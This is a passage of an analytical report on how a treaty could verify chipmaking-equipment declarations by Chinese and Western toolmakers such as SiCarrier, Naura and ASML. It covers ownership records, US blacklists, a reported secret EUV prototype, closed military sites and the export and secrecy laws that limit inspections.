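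Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group may have acquired SiCarrier after 2022 or left it out of the consolidated accounts. The auditor gave the accounts a clean opinion, but in either case they don't help trace SiCarrier's machines. A separate organisation chart from the group lists nine main companies that it controls or partly owns, including Pengxinwei (PXW), a fab that works with Huawei, but not SiCarrier.

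The House Select Committee on the CCP identified SiCarrier subsidiaries that make etching tools, lithography machines, precision optics and chipmaking chemicals, and found that one man, Yu Hai, was legal representative, manager or director of each. One of them is Yuliangsheng, but according to *Innovation under Pressure*, SiCarrier owns only half of it and a Shanghai firm, Chuangkewei, owns the other half. If a treaty made companies declare only for majority-owned subsidiaries, an even split would leave Yuliangsheng out of SiCarrier's declaration.

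Huawei does not appear in this chain of shareholders, but it has other ties to SiCarrier. According to Yicai Global, SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei engineering unit. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, developed one of the software tools that SiCarrier offers, and that PXW tests SiCarrier's machines. The American committee says the Shenzhen group also owns PXW and two other fabs, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, which the committee links to Huawei's chip production.

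A form covering only shareholders would therefore list SiCarrier as a city-owned company with no connection to Huawei. To show the relationship, the form would have to include who designs the machines, who tests them and who gets the first ones.

A stock market listing might not reveal all this. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions risk, says Chinese chip firms might play down their Huawei ties when they go public because such ties can attract US sanctions and scare off investors, and because the Chinese government may want to keep Huawei's suppliers out of sight.

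TrendForce's *China’s SiCarrier Reportedly Seeks $2.8B in Major Fundraising Push After SEMICON Splash* (2025), relaying Reuters, reported that Shenzhen wanted to raise $2.8 billion from outside investors by selling about a quarter of a SiCarrier unit, which would value the unit at about $11 billion. Five months later the committee wrote that SiCarrier had raised the $2.8 billion, but it cited the same Reuters story, which described a sale still under discussion. State firms were among the interested buyers, so even a completed sale might not have created shareholders independent of the government.

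SiCarrier's commercial claims are just as hard to verify. It displayed 31 machines at a Shanghai trade fair in 2025 and claims to have tools in most of China's advanced fabs. *Innovation under Pressure* describes its scale, revenue and client list as unverified. One Chinese commentator accused SiCarrier and the Shenzhen government of hyping the company to raise the future value of its shares. A toolmaker courting investors may be tempted to overstate how many machines it has delivered, whereas inspectors usually worry that a company will declare too few.

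### What Western companies' private records can show

Western toolmakers keep far more detailed records than they publish. The best evidence is the committee's October 2025 study, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The committee asked Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron for data on their business in China, and all five cooperated. Together they account for roughly 80–85% of the world market.

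Over 11 months the committee collected sales figures for the fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, a list of each company's 30 largest customers in China, and details of export licence applications. It showed each company a summary of the relevant findings and asked for comments. It did not audit the data, and it assumed in its calculations that the companies told the truth.

The five companies took in $38 billion in revenue from China in 2024, or 39% of their worldwide revenue. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of that, or about $26 billion. Since 2022, each company had more than doubled the share of its worldwide revenue that came from state-owned enterprises in China.

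A customer counted as state-owned only if the Chinese government ultimately owned at least 50.1% of it. Naura itself would probably count as private by this test, since the city of Beijing controls it with less than half the shares. The 69% figure is therefore more likely to understate than overstate the Chinese state's influence over these customers.

ASML's data show how private records can complete public ones. According to its annual report, ASML sold 418 lithography machines worldwide in 2024. The committee obtained the number that went to China and calculated a share of 59% (about 247 machines), up from 29% in 2022. China's share of ASML's revenue in 2024 was only 36%, because ASML sells its most expensive machines elsewhere, so an estimate of machines sold to China based on published revenue would have been far too low.

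Customer lists can also reveal shifts in sales that regional totals hide. Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under US restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to the wider group of companies that were under restrictions by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee inferred that Lam may have redirected sales from restricted fabs to new ones doing the same work. It did not accuse Lam of breaking the law, and the new fabs may simply have been expanding. In either case, an inspector who had the customers' names would know which new fabs to visit.

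Even five cooperative companies did not produce comparable data. Applied Materials used a November 2024 list of restricted customers and left out their affiliates, whereas the others used a February 2025 list and included them, so the committee had to drop Applied Materials from some comparisons. The companies' fiscal years also differed. The committee seems to have confused its own categories too, because a footnote reverses what the main text says about American companies' sales to restricted customers.

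Governments hold a second set of records in the form of export licences. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates from 2021 to 2024. The US Commerce Department approved 110, refused 22, returned 32 without a decision and had yet to decide the other 32. Inspectors could compare approved licences with declared shipments, although a licence doesn't prove that the company shipped the machine. Naura needs no export licence to sell a machine to a fab in Beijing, so no such record exists for its domestic sales.

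Chinese negotiators could cite the study as evidence that customer lists lead to new sanctions. The committee took confidential customer data, named Chinese fabs in its findings and recommended cutting off many of them.

### The case for and against trusting a state-owned company

State ownership might make a treaty easier to carry out. If Beijing agreed to declarations, Shenzhen's state-assets commission could order SiCarrier to comply without having to persuade any private shareholder. Channels for such orders already exist. The Communist Party committee at Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group reviewed 243 major matters in 2022 before they went to the company's other decision-makers. The board passed 45 proposals that year, and managers acted on all of them.

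Chinese authorities can also direct companies that have outside shareholders. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that SMIC, which is publicly listed, reserved most of its advanced capacity for Huawei under pressure from the central government. SMIC's yields on Huawei's large AI chips were low, so a purely commercial company would probably not have chosen to do this.

But a government that can order companies to disclose information can use the same channels to order them to hide it, and it need not put the order in writing. Beijing never published its 50% rule for domestic equipment, and it could just as informally order a company to leave 20 machines off a list.

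The central government may also have less control over these companies in practice than on paper. *Innovation under Pressure* describes a rivalry between the national planning agency, which backs Huawei, and the industry ministry, which with the Big Fund supports a wider range of firms and resents Huawei's influence. Cities have interests of their own and sometimes resist mergers that would move control elsewhere. Shenzhen might therefore understate SiCarrier's output to Beijing as well as to foreign inspectors. But the rivalry could help inspectors, since officials who back Naura have little reason to protect SiCarrier.

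Western governments have influence too, though less of it comes from ownership. None of them controls ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research or Tokyo Electron. The Bank of Japan holds Tokyo Electron shares through index funds it bought to support the economy. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, a large customer of the toolmakers.

Export law gives governments much more power over the toolmakers. After the Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's best immersion machines in late 2023, Chinese orders for two of the models fell to zero. ASML and Tokyo Electron also gave confidential data to a committee of the US Congress, although neither is American. Beijing could reasonably argue that Washington might also press them to conceal something. The difference from Chinese toolmakers is that a Western company can take its government to court, and its managers do not owe their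 jobs to a state shareholder. These protections make secret orders harder to enforce but do not rule them out.

### Whose records could confirm a declaration

A state-owned toolmaker's declaration is useful even if inspectors do not trust it, because it commits the company to particular serial numbers and sites, and any machine found elsewhere is a violation. But to rule out undeclared machines, inspectors need records from people the state does not direct.

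Suppose hiding a machine requires false records from the toolmaker, the fab that bought it and a supplier, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being willing to lie. If they decide independently, the chance that all three lie is 1 in 1,000. If a single owner decides for all of them, the chance is 1 in 10, so the second and third sets of records add nothing. Real companies fall between these extremes.

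SiCarrier and PXW are close to the single-owner case. The same Shenzhen group owns SiCarrier, which builds the machines, and PXW, the fab that tests them. The city's state-assets commission also chooses the group's auditor. An inspector who compared SiCarrier's shipments with PXW's receipts and the audited accounts would, in effect, be relying on the city of Shenzhen for all three.

Naura and AMEC also have auditors who answer to outside shareholders. This gives some assurance, because overstating profits could lead to regulatory action and lawsuits. But auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. Naura forecast revenue of 27.6–31.8 billion yuan for 2024. If it left out ten machines at a hypothetical price of 20 million yuan each, it would understate its revenue by less than 1%. It could also record the sale correctly in its accounts and omit the machines only from the treaty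 declaration. An auditor would not notice the false declaration, or a machine that had moved to another building, unless the treaty paid for a separate count. Mainland audit firms would do the work, and foreign regulators have had trouble inspecting those firms.

Minority shareholders are an even weaker check. They want to know whether Naura makes money, and a secret sale to a favored fab may be profitable. They would have reason to complain if the state made the company give machines away or sell them at a loss, but they seldom see individual contracts.

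Customers' records are the most promising, and the committee's 69% figure matters again here. When ASML sells to a Chinese state-owned fab, the seller and buyer answer to different governments and have no obvious reason to cover for each other, so their records can confirm each other. When Naura sells to the same fab, the Chinese state has influence over both. Inspectors would therefore have good evidence about ASML's machines in China but poor evidence about the Chinese machines beside them.

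Foreign customers could independently confirm what a Chinese toolmaker had shipped, but Chinese toolmakers have few of them. The committee noted with alarm that a chipmaker with operations in the United States had approved tools from ACM Research, which the committee describes as a Chinese producer, for its production line. It recommended that Washington bar fabs anywhere in the world from using Chinese tools alongside American and allied ones. Such a ban would protect Western companies' sales but remove some of these customers.

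Suppliers' records would probably reveal more about ASML than about SiCarrier. According to the committee, toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. ASML gets all its critical optics from the German company Zeiss, so Zeiss's delivery records would be a good check on ASML's output. The check would be imperfect because ASML owns nearly a quarter of the Zeiss unit that makes the optics. SiCarrier claims that it develops all its core components itself or gets them from strategic partners. If that is true, outside suppliers could confirm little of its output.

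## Military links and undisclosed projects

Inspectors could make up for a state-owned toolmaker's weak records by visiting its factories and customers, but only if the host government lets them in. Governments seldom admit foreigners to places that do military work, and a fab can make chips for weapons and for phones on the same machines. China also appears to have built an EUV prototype in secret, in a laboratory that would not be on a list of toolmakers.

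### How far military-civil fusion reaches

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and facilities between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 became head of a new Communist Party commission to direct it. Late that year the State Council, China's cabinet, told the defence industry to open more of its work to private firms, share laboratories and large equipment with civilian users, and transfer technology in both directions. These are instructions to officials, so they are weak evidence of what any particular company does.

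In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), written for CNAS, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that much of the strategy was still an aspiration and that private firms faced high barriers to defence work. They were disputing a view common among American officials, who have often talked as if the policy already gave the army everything a Chinese company knows. Later research by CSET found more mixing of civilian and military work in AI, where private companies and civilian universities won many of the Chinese army's contracts.

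Neither finding shows much about toolmakers, which are usually a step further from the army. An army buys missiles and radios, and the fab that made the chips inside them may have bought its tools for ordinary commercial reasons. But there are exceptions. Naura also makes precision electronic components, some of them for aerospace. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state conglomerate that develops military radars, has subsidiaries that build ion implanters and polishing machines. An agreement covering every company that assembles tools would require China to admit inspectors to parts of a defence contractor.

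### What the American blacklists establish

Officials from several US agencies can put an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List if specific facts suggest that its activities threaten US national security or foreign policy. They do not have to show any link to an army. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a defence law. Tang (2026) explained in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* that this list covers companies that the Chinese military controls and companies thought to contribute to China's defence industry.

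| Toolmaker | Entity List | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|
| SMEE | Added December 2022 | Not on the June 2026 list |
| Naura | Added December 2024 | Not on the June 2026 list |
| SiCarrier | Added December 2024 | Not on the June 2026 list |
| AMEC | Not among the additions of either date | On it from January to June 2021 and January to December 2024; not on the June 2026 list |

The Commerce Department added SMEE to the Entity List in a group of 36 organisations, for reasons that ranged from support for China's military modernisation to human rights abuses. It added Naura and SiCarrier in a much larger group, and said it wanted to restrict China's ability to make advanced chips for military use. That reason rests on what the chips could do, so it would apply even if neither toolmaker had ever dealt with the army. US export law makes Entity List decisions hard to challenge in court, although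 a company can ask the agencies to take it off the list.

The Pentagon's decisions are easier to challenge, and AMEC has twice been removed from its blacklist. The first removal took more than four months of argument, according to a company statement in Yicai Global's *AMEC* (2024). After the Pentagon listed it again, AMEC sued in August 2024. DatacenterDynamics reported AMEC's complaint that the Pentagon had given only "a single basis" for the decision. Bloomberg's *China's AMEC Dropped From Pentagon Blacklist After Suing US* (2024) reported that AMEC strongly denied any links to the Chinese army. The Department of Defense removed the company that December "based on current information". No judge had ruled on the evidence, so the removal does not establish whether AMEC has military links.

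The Pentagon now publishes its reasons for designating companies as Chinese military companies, and many of them have little to do with weapons. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists SMIC solely because the central government's state-assets commission indirectly owns it, and Huawei because it has ties to the same commission and to the industry ministry. Other companies are listed partly because the Chinese government had named them "Little Giants", a label for promising specialised firms. Only one entry, for Geosun, mentions a licence for military production.

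The Pentagon could perhaps make a similar case against Naura, which the city of Beijing controls. A company's absence from the list does not clear it of military work, because the law behind the list covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. SMEE and SiCarrier may do too little business there to be covered.

Judges have recently become more sceptical of the Pentagon's 1260H list. In June 2026, WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) described the Pentagon as successful in defending its decisions under administrative law. By August, an appeals court had held that the department violated a laser sensor maker's due process rights when it relisted the company (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

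In November the Pentagon removed the drug-services company WuXi AppTec from its list of Chinese military companies under a court order. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), the judge found that officials had confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi the fund owned. A small fund could put half its money into a large company and still own almost none of it.

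The memory-chip maker CXMT's lawsuit against the Pentagon is closer to the toolmakers' situation. A lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) expects it to test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-assets regulator are enough for a company to count as military. If they are, hardly any large Chinese toolmaker could be sure of staying off the list.

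Inspectors could use the lists to decide which companies to ask about, but the lists would not identify the buildings where military work takes place. They also give companies a reason to withhold that information. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, warns that a company on the Pentagon's list runs a higher risk of further export and investment restrictions. If Naura declared that one of its workshops supplied the army, it would give Washington better evidence than Washington has published so far.

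### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a machine that a treaty would struggle to cover. According to two people with knowledge of the project, a team of former ASML engineers completed an EUV prototype in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced models are about the size of a school bus. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

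One recruit received a signing bonus and an identification card in a false name. Inside, he found former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. The two people said the project was classified under national security, and that nobody outside was to know what the engineers were building or even that they were there. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes that work on the project. It keeps its own teams apart, so few employees know the project's full scope. Some sleep on site during the working week, and those on the more sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones.

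The team got many of its parts from older ASML machines and second-hand dealers, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. Two sources said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines to learn how to copy them, and a camera above each desk records the work.

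The account relies on unnamed people, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese authorities responded to it. But another source independently confirmed the false identities, and Reuters found supporting evidence in public records. For example, a team led by ASML's former head of light source technology had filed eight Chinese patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and an auction site had listed older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025.

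Two later reports make it harder to dismiss the project as a rumour, though neither shows that the Shenzhen machine works as described. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, had confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography. A week later, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) described a 15-watt prototype from a Shanghai start-up that was still three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial sources produce several hundred watts.

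The prototype would escape a declaration scheme for several reasons. Reuters names neither SMEE nor SiCarrier as its builder. The government runs the project and Huawei coordinates it, so a treaty that placed duties only on toolmakers might not cover it. The machine might also never ship, and if the laboratory prints chips on it on site, there would be no shipment to inspect or customer record of delivery. An exemption for prototypes could also cover years of test production.

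*China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report about a different machine, the flagship of the Chinese lithography suppliers that Huawei is funding. Its parts are easier to trace because it reportedly uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, each set must have come out of an ASML machine or gone missing on the way to one. Zeiss and ASML could check the serial numbers, and the number of missing sets would limit how many machines of this kind China could have built. That limit would no longer apply once a Chinese supplier could make lenses of the same quality.

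The builders of these DUV machines are also hard to identify. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China had begun producing its own immersion machines. It also found that a company called Aishengna shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng, the lithography firm part-owned by SiCarrier. Neither company responded to questions. An inspector would have to find out which of them assembles the machines before asking either for a declaration.

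### Did an ASML machine reach China?

The American suspicion that an ASML EUV machine was operating in China became public six months after the Shenzhen story. The commerce secretary had already raised it with the company. Bloomberg seems to have been the original source. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, 19 June 2026) reported the company's reply that it had never shipped an EUV machine there. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) described the rumour as an object of ridicule.

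ASML's denial does not strictly rule out the suspicion, because a buyer in another country could have resold a machine without ASML shipping anything to China. But a resale would have been hard to hide, because the largest models weigh 180 tons and ASML would expect to hear from an owner who needed parts and service.

A simpler explanation is that American officials had learned of EUV components in China and inferred that China had a whole machine. If Reuters is right that graduates in Shenzhen are dismantling EUV components, some have reached China, but no public evidence confirms this explanation either. A register of complete machines could not test it, because the register could be accurate even if parts from a scrapped machine were in Shenzhen.

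### Defence work on the Western side

Beijing could make its own case that Western toolmakers have military ties. EUV lithography grew partly out of research in the 1990s at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, two American laboratories that also design nuclear weapons. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, chose Applied Materials to develop a new kind of electronic switch for AI. In 2024 Canon shipped one of its newest lithography machines to the DARPA-funded Texas Institute for Electronics, which develops advanced chip packaging for the US military.

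The toolmakers' customers have closer military ties than the toolmakers themselves. The first grant under the 2022 American chip subsidy law went to BAE Systems, a defence contractor, to replace ageing tools at a New Hampshire plant that makes chips for the F-35 fighter. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to expand production of advanced chips for military and intelligence use. Intel, which also makes advanced commercial chips, buys machines from all four Western toolmakers.

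If Beijing used the Pentagon's reasoning, it could easily list Intel. The US government owns about a tenth of the company and pays it to make military chips, which are stronger grounds than the single sentence about SMIC's ownership. Beijing has responded to the American list in other ways. Tang reported that it sanctioned ten American military-related companies in June 2026. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* reproduces a notice that barred Chinese government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, except products made by the companies' subsidiaries established in China.

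These connections would complicate inspections, although they do not make ASML or Tokyo Electron arms makers, any more than SMIC's place on the Pentagon's list makes Naura one. American arms export rules treat showing controlled technical data to a foreigner as an export, even on American soil. If Chinese inspectors asked to check the serial number of an etching machine in a fab that makes both laptop processors and military chips, the operator might need a licence before letting them in, in case they saw controlled data on a screen. The Pentagon would probably object even if the company carefully covered anything sensitive.

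China could then cite the refusal when it closed one of its own fabs to inspectors. It would not have to prove that the fab did military work, since the proof would be the information it was protecting. American officials who suspect that every large Chinese fab serves the army through military-civil fusion would find the claim especially hard to dispute, because if they are right, China has a security reason to close all of them. Kania and Laskai describe military-civil fusion as more limited, which would favor inspections because it implies that China has no such reason to close most of its fabs.

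### Where a site ends

A government that closes a building to inspectors also has to define the building's boundaries. SemiAnalysis described two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. If inspectors may enter only the first fab, they can count every machine in it and still miss a large part of the production line, because wafers could cross to the second fab for their finest exposures and return for the remaining steps.

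Inspectors could detect some of this traffic without entering the second fab. By the earlier estimate, one immersion machine could do all the exposures for at most about 27,000 wafers of 7-nanometre chips a year. If the open fab has ten such machines and sends out 350,000 finished wafers in a year, it has exceeded the 270,000 its machines could handle, so some of the exposures must have been done elsewhere. If it sends out 200,000, inspectors can't tell from this comparison whether it had help, because its own machines could have done all the work.

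Defining a site by the movement of wafers would be safer, so that any buildings linked by a track, tunnel or regular shuttle count as one site. But a host could then put one small military line in a large complex and claim that the whole complex was sensitive. The agreement would therefore need one boundary for declarations, covering everywhere the wafers go, and a smaller one for refusing inspections, covering only the rooms used for military work. The host would still have to declare the machines in those rooms.

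### What a count can show when some sites stay closed

A count of machines would still be useful if a few fabs were closed to inspectors. Suppose toolmakers declare that they have delivered 130 immersion machines to one country. Inspectors find 118 of them in open fabs, and the government says the other 12 are in military ones. Inspectors cannot check this, and some of the 12 may be in an undeclared warehouse. But the other parties know that at most 12 of the declared machines are hidden from inspectors, and can plan for the worst case.

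In the worst case, even 12 machines running nonstop could expose 240,000 to 324,000 wafers of 7-nanometre chips a year. A wafer holds roughly 60 chips of the largest practical size, so these would yield 14–19 million large chips before losses to defects. A real military fab would make far fewer, and many would be small chips of little use for AI. Still, an agreement meant to limit AI could not let each government close as many sites to inspectors as it liked.

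The parties could limit the number of advanced machines in closed sites or ban them there. Much military equipment runs on older chips, which do not need immersion or EUV lithography, so a ban would be less disruptive than it sounds. The United States would probably still resist one because it has just paid Intel to make advanced chips for its armed forces. A limit of ten machines each would be easier to agree on, but it would favor the United States if only the American machines were EUV.

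Portal monitoring could support such a limit. Inspectors outside a closed fab could look for crates large enough to hold a lithography machine and check each one against the declared shipments, without learning what the fab makes. They could still miss a machine that arrived as spare parts.

All of this depends on counting the machines before they enter a closed site. The figure of 12 is reliable only because someone outside recorded all 130 deliveries. If a closed site builds its own machines, as the Shenzhen laboratory reportedly does, inspectors have no deliveries to record and cannot calculate the maximum. An agreement could therefore allow some closed fabs, but inspectors would need access to every place that assembles advanced machines, including government laboratories. A government that refused to open such a laboratory would at least have to declare how many machines were inside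 and let inspectors watch the gates, which in Shenzhen's case would first require Beijing to admit that the laboratory exists.

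## Commercial secrets and the law on sharing them

Most toolmaking sites probably do no military work, but all of them hold commercial secrets. A treaty could not let governments close a building to inspectors just because it holds such secrets, since they could then close every building. Negotiators would have to work out which secrets an inspection would expose, which depends on what the inspectors look at.

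### What inspectors could learn

| What inspectors see | What they could learn | Who has most to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment list | Buyers, models and delivery dates | Chinese toolmakers and the fabs they supply |
| Serial numbers | Total output, if the numbers run in sequence | A toolmaker that keeps its output quiet, such as SMEE |
| Toolmaker's factory floor | Pace of assembly, names of suppliers | Toolmakers on both sides |
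| Customer's fab floor | The mix of tools on a production line | The chipmaker |
| Opened machine | How the parts work and where they came from | Western toolmakers, and any Chinese one using restricted parts |

If ASML had to hand over a shipment list, it would worry more about revealing delivery dates than customers' names. Anyone who saw its deliveries halfway through a quarter could use them to trade its shares before the results came out. Disclosure would also hurt customers, since rival chipmakers could infer from an order for twenty etching tools that the buyer was about to expand.

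One serial number reveals almost nothing. Several can reveal a company's total output if it numbers its machines in sequence. Allied statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. If someone sees k machines and the highest number among them is m, a good estimate of the total is:

m + m/k − 1

Suppose a fab has five SMEE machines and the highest number on their plates is 60. The estimate of SMEE's total is then 60 + 60/5 − 1 = 71. Governments that receive SMEE's declaration would already know the total, but the fab's employees and visitors would not otherwise know it. SMEE could protect itself by numbering its machines at random. This would not hinder inspectors, who only need to match each plate to the list.

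An engineer on a toolmaker's factory floor could work out the pace of production. If 30 machines are in the hall and each takes three months to assemble, the factory makes about 120 a year. Labels on crates may also show who supplies the parts. In a customer's fab, most of the secrets belong to the chipmaker, because the mix of tools gives clues about how it makes its chips.

ASML would lose the most if inspectors opened its machines, since no rival has matched its best designs. A Chinese toolmaker would worry instead about exposing its suppliers. If an inspector found an export-restricted part in a SiCarrier machine, like the parts reportedly used in the Shenzhen EUV prototype, the US and allied governments would want to know who had supplied it.

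### Stolen toolmaking secrets in court

ASML's best-known trade-secret case was about its software for optical proximity correction, which adjusts a circuit pattern in advance so that it prints accurately on the wafer. The program brought in less than 1% of ASML's revenue, according to a news report republished by CSET, but an ASML executive testified that chips made without such a correction would not work.

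In January 2014 Zongchang Yu, a former ASML engineer, founded XTAL in California, and a month later founded Dongfang Jingyuan in Beijing. XTAL hired engineers from the ASML division that wrote the program. One of them, Wanyu Li, had copied all 2 million lines of the program's source code, and put part of it on a server where about 30 engineers from the two companies could read it.

XTAL won a $27 million contract from Samsung in 2016. ASML said XTAL had taken two years to replicate technology that ASML had spent ten years and $100 million developing. XTAL's lawyer admitted that Li stole the code but said the company never used it.

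The jury sided with ASML in November 2018. ASML (2019) announced the final judgment the following May. It awarded ASML $845 million and barred XTAL from working on the disputed software. ASML attributed the sum mainly to the research costs XTAL had saved, and the jury's finding of malice also allowed punitive damages. Because XTAL was bankrupt, ASML expected to collect none of the money, but it stood to receive most of XTAL's intellectual property.

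Prosecutors in Santa Clara County brought a separate criminal case against Yu, Li and another engineer, Song Lan. Li pleaded guilty to a felony and received seven months of electronic monitoring. Lan pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received 90 days of community service. Yu had left for China before officers came to make the arrests, and went on to run Dongfang with government support.

ASML's lawyers told the civil court that the theft was a plot to get technology for the Chinese government. ASML later rejected that claim and blamed employees who wanted to enrich themselves. The judge had told ASML to concentrate on XTAL, so the verdict did not settle whether Beijing was involved.

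Chinese toolmakers have also gone to court to protect their secrets. In 2023 a Shanghai appeals court ruled that Lam Research had infringed AMEC's trade secrets. According to AMEC, the court ordered Lam to destroy a technical document and a photograph of parts inside one of AMEC's etching machines.

An inspector could more easily take such a photograph than copy ASML's source code. The XTAL engineers had worked at ASML and had access to its files. An inspector would visit for only a few days and would have no reason to touch a computer. A treaty could forbid inspectors from connecting anything to a machine or the company's network.

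Inspectors could still remember useful details. ASML's lawyer argued that the stolen material helped XTAL partly because it showed which approaches were dead ends. An experienced lithography engineer might learn something similar by glancing at an unfinished machine. The inspectorate could therefore bar its staff from working for any toolmaker for several years after they leave.

### Export rules on showing technology

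American export rules for commercial technology work much like those for arms. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines a "deemed export" as the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. One form of release is "visual or other inspection by a foreign person of items that reveals" the technology.

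Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese citizen working for an inspectorate in Vienna looked inside an etching machine at Lam's factory in California, Lam could be making an export to China. Similar rules apply to controlled American technology abroad, so ASML might need the US government's permission to show the same inspector an American-designed subsystem in the Netherlands.

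But these rules apply only to "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, make or use an item. A shipment list or a serial plate would probably fall outside them. A hall full of closed machines might too, unless the inspectors could see how workers were assembling them.

The United States already has an exemption that a new treaty could copy. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* covers inspectors who check that countries are not making chemical weapons. They may receive controlled technology through "visual inspection" of American equipment and through conversation, provided business information stays strictly confidential.

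The exemption for chemical inspectors is a better model than the parallel one for nuclear inspectors, which covers goods and software but doesn't mention showing them technology. But the chemical exemption excludes many military items unless the recipient is a close ally, so an equivalent for toolmakers would do little to open a fab to inspectors if it makes military chips on the same lines as laptop processors.

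The Netherlands and Japan rely on other laws. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how both countries added chipmaking equipment to their export controls in 2023. The Dutch government used a power in the EU's export regulation, and Japan used its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to control 23 types of equipment.

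EU law mainly controls technology that leaves the bloc, including by email, and has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. A Chinese inspector could probably look at a Dutch machine in ASML's factory without a licence, but ASML might need one before the inspector sent a detailed technical report to Beijing. Japanese law is closer to the American rule, because a company may need a licence to give listed technology to a non-resident even inside Japan. Each government would have to issue a general licence covering what inspectors see and what they put in their reports.

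### Chinese secrecy and data laws

China has a rule much like the deemed export rule. Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) covers the transfer of controlled items from Chinese citizens and companies to foreign organisations, and counts technical data as an item. AMEC could therefore face the same problem with an American inspector as Lam would with a Chinese one.

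The National People's Congress, China's legislature, has also passed the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* and the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). In spring 2026 the State Council added a regulation on supply chains, Decree 834, which the law firm CMS explains in *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security*.

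| Provision | Operative words in English | What a treaty would need |
|---|---|---|
| State secrets law, Article 13 | "secrets concerning science and technology" | A list of declaration fields that are not state secrets |
| Data security law, Article 36 | No data to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without approval | Standing approval from a named authority |
| Counter-espionage law, Article 4 | Data "related to national security or interests" | Protection for inspectors and for the employees who help them |
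| Export control law, Article 32 | No information that "may endanger national security or interest" | An agreed ruling that declarations do not |
| Decree 834, Article 13 | No supply-chain surveys "in violation of applicable laws" | Recognition that inspections are lawful |

None of these provisions bans sharing outright. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data under treaties, or else on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Article 32 of the export control law also provides for cooperation under treaties. The state secrets law protects only matters that officials have classified through legal procedures, and it allows disclosures that other laws require. China could remove most of the obstacles by signing a treaty and passing a law to carry it out.

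The greater difficulty is that a company may not know what it is allowed to hand over. The American counterintelligence agency NCSC (2023) warned that any document could become relevant to China's national security under the country's counter-espionage law. This is a rival government's interpretation, but the law does not define "national security or interests".

According to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021), breaking Article 36 can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan. Gibson Dunn (2021) notes that the law does not identify the authority that gives approval. A cautious manager at AMEC would refuse any request that Beijing had not specifically cleared, so a general promise to cooperate would not be enough, and the government would need to approve the form field by field.

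The state secrets law may be less of an obstacle to declaring ordinary sales. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains that the 2024 revision mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. A company that worked on the classified EUV project would be in that group, but it would be harder to argue that the number of etching machines AMEC sold to a commercial fab is a state secret.

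The law could even protect ASML's secrets, because it covers secrets that China has promised foreign countries it will keep. Beijing could classify any ASML records it received under a treaty and punish an official who passed them to SMEE.

China's counter-espionage law lets security officers examine electronic devices, search people they suspect of espionage and stop them from leaving the country. Inspectors would need immunity for themselves, their notes and their equipment. The Chinese engineers who answered their questions would need separate protection, because diplomatic immunity for foreigners would not cover them.

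Lawyers disagree about Article 13 of Decree 834. CMS and another firm, in Steptoe's *Two Regulations, One Direction*, read it as a reminder of existing laws that creates no new ban. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, describes it as a ban on unauthorised audits. The dispute may not matter much for a treaty, because inspections would be authorised. Steptoe expects Chinese authorities to accept checks more readily under multilateral frameworks that China has joined.

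### Sanctions on one side, copying on the other

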